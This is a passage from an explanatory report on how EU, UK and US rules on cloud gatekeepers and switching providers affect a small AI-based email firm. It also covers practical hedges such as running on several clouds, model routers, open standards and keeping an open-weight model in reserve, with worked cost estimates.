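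Amazon's associate general counsel, Andrew DeVore, also objected that the designation could deter the building of infrastructure that Europe needs, slow access to AI and raise costs (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*). Making it easier to leave should reduce what a provider earns from customers who can't leave now, as it does in Biglaiser and colleagues' model. But Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026 because it couldn't meet demand, and it has already sold most of its 2027 capacity, so revenue from captive customers doesn't seem to be funding its new data centres.

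### The duties that fit, and the ones that don't

The table shows the duties that matter most for a cloud, assuming that AWS hosts the email firm.

| Duty on the gatekeeper | What it could mean for the firm |
|---|---|
| Don't use business customers' private data to compete with them | Amazon can't study the firm's usage before launching its own email assistant |
| Give business users free, continuous access to their data | The firm can copy its records to a rival cloud as they change |
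| Don't restrict switching between software reached through the service | Shops can replace one program hosted on AWS with another |
| Don't set disproportionate conditions for leaving | AWS can't impose a heavy exit penalty |

A Commission official told reporters that penalties and data-retention periods are among the conditions the last duty could reach, Faisal writes.

EU lawmakers wrote most of the DMA's other duties with app stores, search engines and phones in mind. *Can Europe's Digital Markets Act and Data Act Rein in Cloud Hyperscalers?* (Tyagi, 2026) counts only about ten provisions that apply to cloud and calls the set very limited. The duty to offer business users fair and non-discriminatory access covers app stores, search engines and social networks but not cloud services, so it can't stop AWS from giving a large model developer GPUs ahead of a start-up.

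Even the duties that look suitable may protect the wrong customers. The law distinguishes business users, who use a service to supply others, from end users, who don't. The email firm is a business user of its host, while a factory that runs its payroll on the same host would be an end user. Read literally, the law gives only end users the freedom to switch software, so the email firm would have to rely on business users' separate right to their data.

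Sources also disagree about whether AWS and Azure must already provide interoperability, which lets different companies' systems work together. Open Markets Institute Europe lists it among their current duties. But Ribera, the commissioner in charge, said only that cloud providers may face interoperability requirements in future, according to Faisal. Tyagi's list also doesn't include the DMA's main rule on the subject. AWS and Azure will probably argue for the narrower reading.

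The Commission is still investigating whether the DMA suits cloud services. It opened this inquiry on the same day as the other two and gave itself about 18 months, so a report is due around May 2027, just before the compliance deadline. In July 2026 it held expert roundtables on interoperability and on the financial and other terms of cloud contracts, as the European Commission's *What is the Digital Markets Act (DMA)* page describes. These are roughly the subjects that the existing duties don't cover. The inquiry could lead to new rules, according to Slaughter and May's *Cloud and AI in focus for DMA*. Designating AWS and Azure before it ends means they may have to comply twice, but waiting would have left the existing duties unused for at least another six months.

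### What the Data Act does about leaving

The EU's Data Act has applied to cloud contracts since September 2025 and covers providers of every size. A provider can't require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible, and the customer can also ask for longer. With two months' notice and a 30-day move, the email firm would have about three months. Its move needs two and a half months of work, so it could give notice before it started rewriting and still finish, though with little time to spare.

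Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge a departing customer no more than what the provider spends on the switch. From that date it may charge nothing, not even egress fees. The ban applies only to switching, so a provider may still charge a customer that runs two clouds side by side for moving data between them, but only at cost.

The technical rules differ by type of service. Providers of raw computing and storage must take reasonable steps to help customers get comparable results elsewhere. Providers of databases and other tools must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format. Amazon must therefore let customers take their records out of DynamoDB, but nobody has to build a compatible database to replace it, so customers still need to rewrite the software that used it.

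The table applies the rules to the email firm. The last column assumes that the Commission treats a bill for unused committed spending as a disproportionate condition for leaving AWS or Azure.

| Part of the move | No rules | Data Act, from January 2027 | Data Act and DMA at their most generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Running both systems | $7,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
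| Unused committed spending | $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| Egress fees | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $45,000 | $40,000 | $32,000 |
| Months to break even | 30 | 27 | 21 |

The $8,000 charge may well still be allowed, because the Data Act permits early termination penalties and the firm got a lower price in return for its promise. A provider could reasonably ask for the discount back. If the Commission banned these penalties, providers would probably offer smaller discounts.

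In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would ease some of the switching rules for smaller providers and for custom-built services under older contracts, but keep the ban on switching charges. Small hosts had a fair complaint about the rules, because a ten-person company has to rewrite its contracts and build export tools just as AWS does, with far fewer customers to spread the cost over.

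Some critics think the Data Act makes the DMA designations unnecessary. *Why Use the Digital Markets Act for Cloud?* (Unekbas, 2026) argues that the Commission already has a purpose-built law that it hasn't finished implementing, and should show why that law isn't enough before assigning scarce enforcement staff to another. *Brussels vs. Brussels*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that AWS and Microsoft could face two sets of rules with different timelines, enforcement and portability requirements, and that the uncertainty could slow the building of cloud capacity in Europe.

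Others think that the Data Act and the DMA together do too little. *Where next for cloud market regulation in Europe?*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, points out that the Data Act doesn't deal with unfair licensing, committed spending or cloud credits. The DMA hardly helps with these either, except possibly with the cost of breaking a commitment. Unekbas is probably right that the Data Act is the better tool for helping customers switch providers, but the DMA, unlike the Data Act, can stop Amazon from using its customers' data against them.

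### Britain's voluntary promises

In July 2025 the panel that had investigated the cloud market for Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended that the CMA give priority to investigating whether AWS and Microsoft should have strategic market status, which would allow it to regulate them. On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary commitments from the two companies on egress fees and interoperability. The most concrete result so far is that customers get 180 days instead of 60 to leave without fees.

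The board's choice was quicker, because an investigation into strategic market status takes up to nine months and the CMA would then have had to write and consult on each rule. But the CMA can't fine a company for breaking a voluntary promise, so its main threat is to open the investigation after all. ICLE treats the British decision as evidence that the EU has gone too far, because the UK had studied the same firms on a fuller record. That is a fair reading of the board's decision, but the panel that assembled the record wanted the stronger option.

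The commitments do not change Microsoft's licence prices. The CMA is dealing with those in its separate case on Microsoft's business software, which it must decide by 13 February 2027. If it gives Microsoft strategic market status, it could then require fairer terms for rival clouds that resell Windows Server, or equal access to office software for AI products that compete with Copilot. Either rule would need its own consultation.

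The email firm doesn't pay Microsoft's server prices, but it needs access to Outlook mailboxes, which egress rules can't provide. The software case therefore matters more to the firm than everything Britain has done about the cloud.

### The United States relies on lawsuits

The United States has no equivalent of the DMA. Its agencies bring cases against individual companies, and those cases take years. *Two Rulings, One Lesson* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, notes that ChatGPT did not exist when the Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020. By the time the judge chose remedies in September 2025, he thought generative AI had changed the market. He declined to make Google sell Chrome, but he barred exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine and Gemini assistant and ordered the company to share some search data with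 rivals.

CCIA concludes that technology markets move too fast for this kind of intervention. The same history could instead suggest that authorities need rules they can apply in less than five years. The DMA allows for change, since the Commission must review each designation at least every three years and can withdraw it when the facts no longer support it. But CCIA's objection is stronger against rules that fix a technical design. A law requiring today's connection formats for AI agents might be out of date before the first court challenge ended.

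The nearest American counterpart would be the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products. A Senate committee approved a version in 2022, but the Senate never voted on it. CCIA's *AICOA Would Import the Costs of the EU’s DMA to the U.S* (2026) argues that Congress can now judge the idea by its results in Europe. According to press reports, the FTC began a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024 that covered its cloud and software licensing. For now, American start-ups are protected mainly by their contracts and by any European protections that providers choose to extend to them.

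### What the rules leave alone

The measures overlap a good deal, mostly on the cheaper parts of the problem.

| Measure | What it acts on | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| EU designations of AWS and Azure | Conditions for leaving, access to data, use of customers' data | Rewriting, licence prices, size of discounts |
| EU Data Act | Egress fees, notice periods, export of data | Most rewriting, licence prices, committed spending, credits |
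| UK commitments | Egress fees, connections between clouds | Most rewriting, licence prices |
| UK case on Microsoft's software | Licence terms and access to office software, if rules follow | Cloud fees, rewriting |
| US antitrust cases | One company's conduct | Everything outside the case |

None of these measures creates computing capacity, so the right to switch clouds without a fee does not help a customer if the rival cloud has no GPUs to rent.

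These rules also mostly leave out model developers. The email firm pays three times as much for its model as for hosting, but the DMA's list of services has no category for AI models. The new designations may cover models that a customer rents through AWS or Azure, but they do not cover the same models bought directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Switching models is easier, so there is less need for a rule, at least until stored conversations and agent tools make it harder.

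### Using several clouds

The best-known way for firms to reduce dependence is to use more than one cloud. In a 2024 survey by the software company Flexera, 89% of organisations did so. Most respondents worked for larger organisations, however, and the CMA found the practice much less common among small and medium-sized customers. The most common arrangement in the survey was to keep different applications on different clouds. This limits the damage from one provider's outage and helps in negotiations, but each application still depends on a single provider.

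A spare copy of the whole product is a stronger defence but costs more. Suppose the email firm spends $1,500 a month on a small server and an up-to-date copy of its database on a second cloud, and another $1,000 a month on two days of an engineer's time to keep the spare ready. That comes to $30,000 a year. Without the spare, a full day's outage would cost the firm about $1,700 in refunds. If 50 users left for a year as a result, it would lose another $20,100, after savings on their model use and card fees. The spare would therefore have to prevent more than one such day a year to pay for itself. Recent outages suggest it wouldn't, and it would not have helped in November 2026, when the mailboxes themselves were down.

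Duplication is easier to justify for software that runs a hospital ward or a bank's payments, because one day's outage can cost more than years of maintaining a duplicate system. Regulators often require a backup plan for such software anyway.

### Model routers

A router is a program that chooses which of several models should handle each request from a product. It can switch to another model when one fails, or send easy requests to a cheap one. Firms can install free routing software or use a hosted service. OpenRouter, the best-known hosted router, has charged a 5.5% fee on the credit that customers buy. On the email firm's monthly model bill of $15,000, that fee would be $825, lowering its margin from 52% to about 50%.

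The gain in reliability depends on who runs the router. Two independent models would almost never fail at once, so having both would eliminate nearly all of the 8.8 hours a year that the firm might lose to model failures. But every request now depends on the router. If a hosted router also works 99.9% of the time, it is down for 8.8 hours a year, and the firm pays $825 a month to replace the model supplier's downtime with the router supplier's. Running the router on the firm's own server avoids this, since the product is already down whenever that server is.

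Routing may do more to cut costs than to prevent downtime. In 2024, researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere built a router called RouteLLM and trained it to predict which questions needed the stronger of two models. Compared with using GPT-4 for everything, it cut costs by 85% on one test and 35% on another while keeping 95% of GPT-4's performance. A firm's savings depend on how many of its requests are easy. The email firm could get much of the benefit from a simple rule, since sending two emails in five to Claude Haiku 5.5 would save it $5,700 a month. Many companies already use several models, but there seem to be no good figures on how many have a router that can switch between them during an outage.

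### Open standards and contracts

Open standards are meant to reduce the cost of rewriting software for a different cloud, a cost that regulators barely affect. Kubernetes, a free system for running packaged programs on many servers, works in much the same way on every large cloud. In a 2024 survey by the foundation that oversees it, about 80% of organisations ran Kubernetes in production, although respondents are likely to be enthusiasts. A firm that uses Kubernetes and an ordinary open-source database can move its program with few changes, but it still has to rebuild its access permissions, network settings and monitoring.

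Standard tools also take effort to run. A three-person firm may spend more time maintaining Kubernetes than it would spend switching providers once, and is probably better off with a plain server. Choosing a widely used database is an easier precaution, because the firm gives up only the convenience of the provider's own product.

A firm can protect itself against sudden changes, such as a price rise, a suspended account or a retired model, if it can negotiate its contracts, but small firms usually can't negotiate. The Digital Omnibus came with draft contract terms for cloud services, which should give small customers a fairer starting point, but providers don't have to use them.

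The email firm writes its own contracts with the shops, so it can avoid promising them more than its suppliers promise it. If its terms offer shops a credit for lost days but exclude liability for lost sales, a supplier's failure costs the firm much less. Adding these terms costs nothing, though some shops may ask for more and go elsewhere.

### Keeping an open-weight model in reserve

Running a very large open-weight model all the time would cost the email firm more than it pays now, but storing a 500-gigabyte model as a backup would cost only about $12 a month at typical cloud prices. The copy would protect the firm if the developer withdrew the model or a government restricted later downloads. It wouldn't protect the firm against a GPU shortage, because the firm would still have to rent eight GPUs to run the model.

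Few large companies rely on open-weight models. In Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 survey, these models handled about 13% of companies' AI work, down from 19% six months earlier. On OpenRouter, by contrast, Chinese open-weight models alone drew about two-thirds of activity in July 2026. The year between the two figures explains some of the gap, and Menlo's respondents probably shop around less than OpenRouter's customers.

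### European and publicly backed clouds

A European firm can also switch from American providers to European ones such as OVHcloud, Scaleway and Hetzner, which rent ordinary servers, often at lower prices but usually with fewer ready-made databases and AI tools. Local providers had 15% of the European market in 2024, Kirkwood reports, down from 29% in 2017 by Synergy's estimates. Their revenue roughly tripled in those years, but the American providers grew faster. The preface to Manganelli's *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, a study for the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, blames fragmented markets, limited access to capital and the unintended effects of EU regulation.

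Many customers of these clouds worry more about foreign control than about price. American law can require an American company to hand over data that it stores in Europe, and some governments fear that the American government could order a service cut off. To keep such customers, AWS opened a separate European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with European staff and management. Critics reply that Amazon still owns it. If the email firm moved to a European host, it would have one fewer American supplier but would still depend on American companies for its model, its mailboxes and probably its card network.

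Governments also pay for computing directly, which is the only approach here that adds capacity. The EU's AI Factories give start-ups free time on public supercomputers. The smallest grants are 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for 26 days, and would cost about $13,700 at $2.74 an hour. That would be enough for the email firm to fine-tune a model, but not to answer shoppers' emails for a year, which the programme isn't meant to fund.

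India subsidises everyday use as well. By late 2025 its government's AI programme had secured about 38,000 GPUs, which approved start-ups and researchers could rent for an average of 65 rupees (about 75 cents) an hour. If that rate applied to the eight H100s that a very large open-weight model needs, they would cost about $4,400 a month instead of $16,000. A firm of the email company's size could then run such a model for less than a third of its present model bill. The state pays part of the difference, and officials choose who gets the GPUs, so an unknown founder may still have trouble getting access.

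The EU hopes to put €20 billion into up to five AI "gigafactories", around a tenth of what Amazon alone planned to spend in 2026. In October 2025 the Commission also opened a tender for sovereign cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years. A public contract may help a small provider more than a grant would, because the provider can borrow against it.

Von Thun and Colville, in *Taming the Hyperscalers*, argue that supporting local clouds won't work unless regulators also break the largest providers' hold on the market. They may be right about customers with years of software built on AWS or Azure, who won't move just because a subsidised alternative exists. But a new AI business has nothing to move, and will choose a European cloud if it offers the necessary GPUs and tools at an affordable price.
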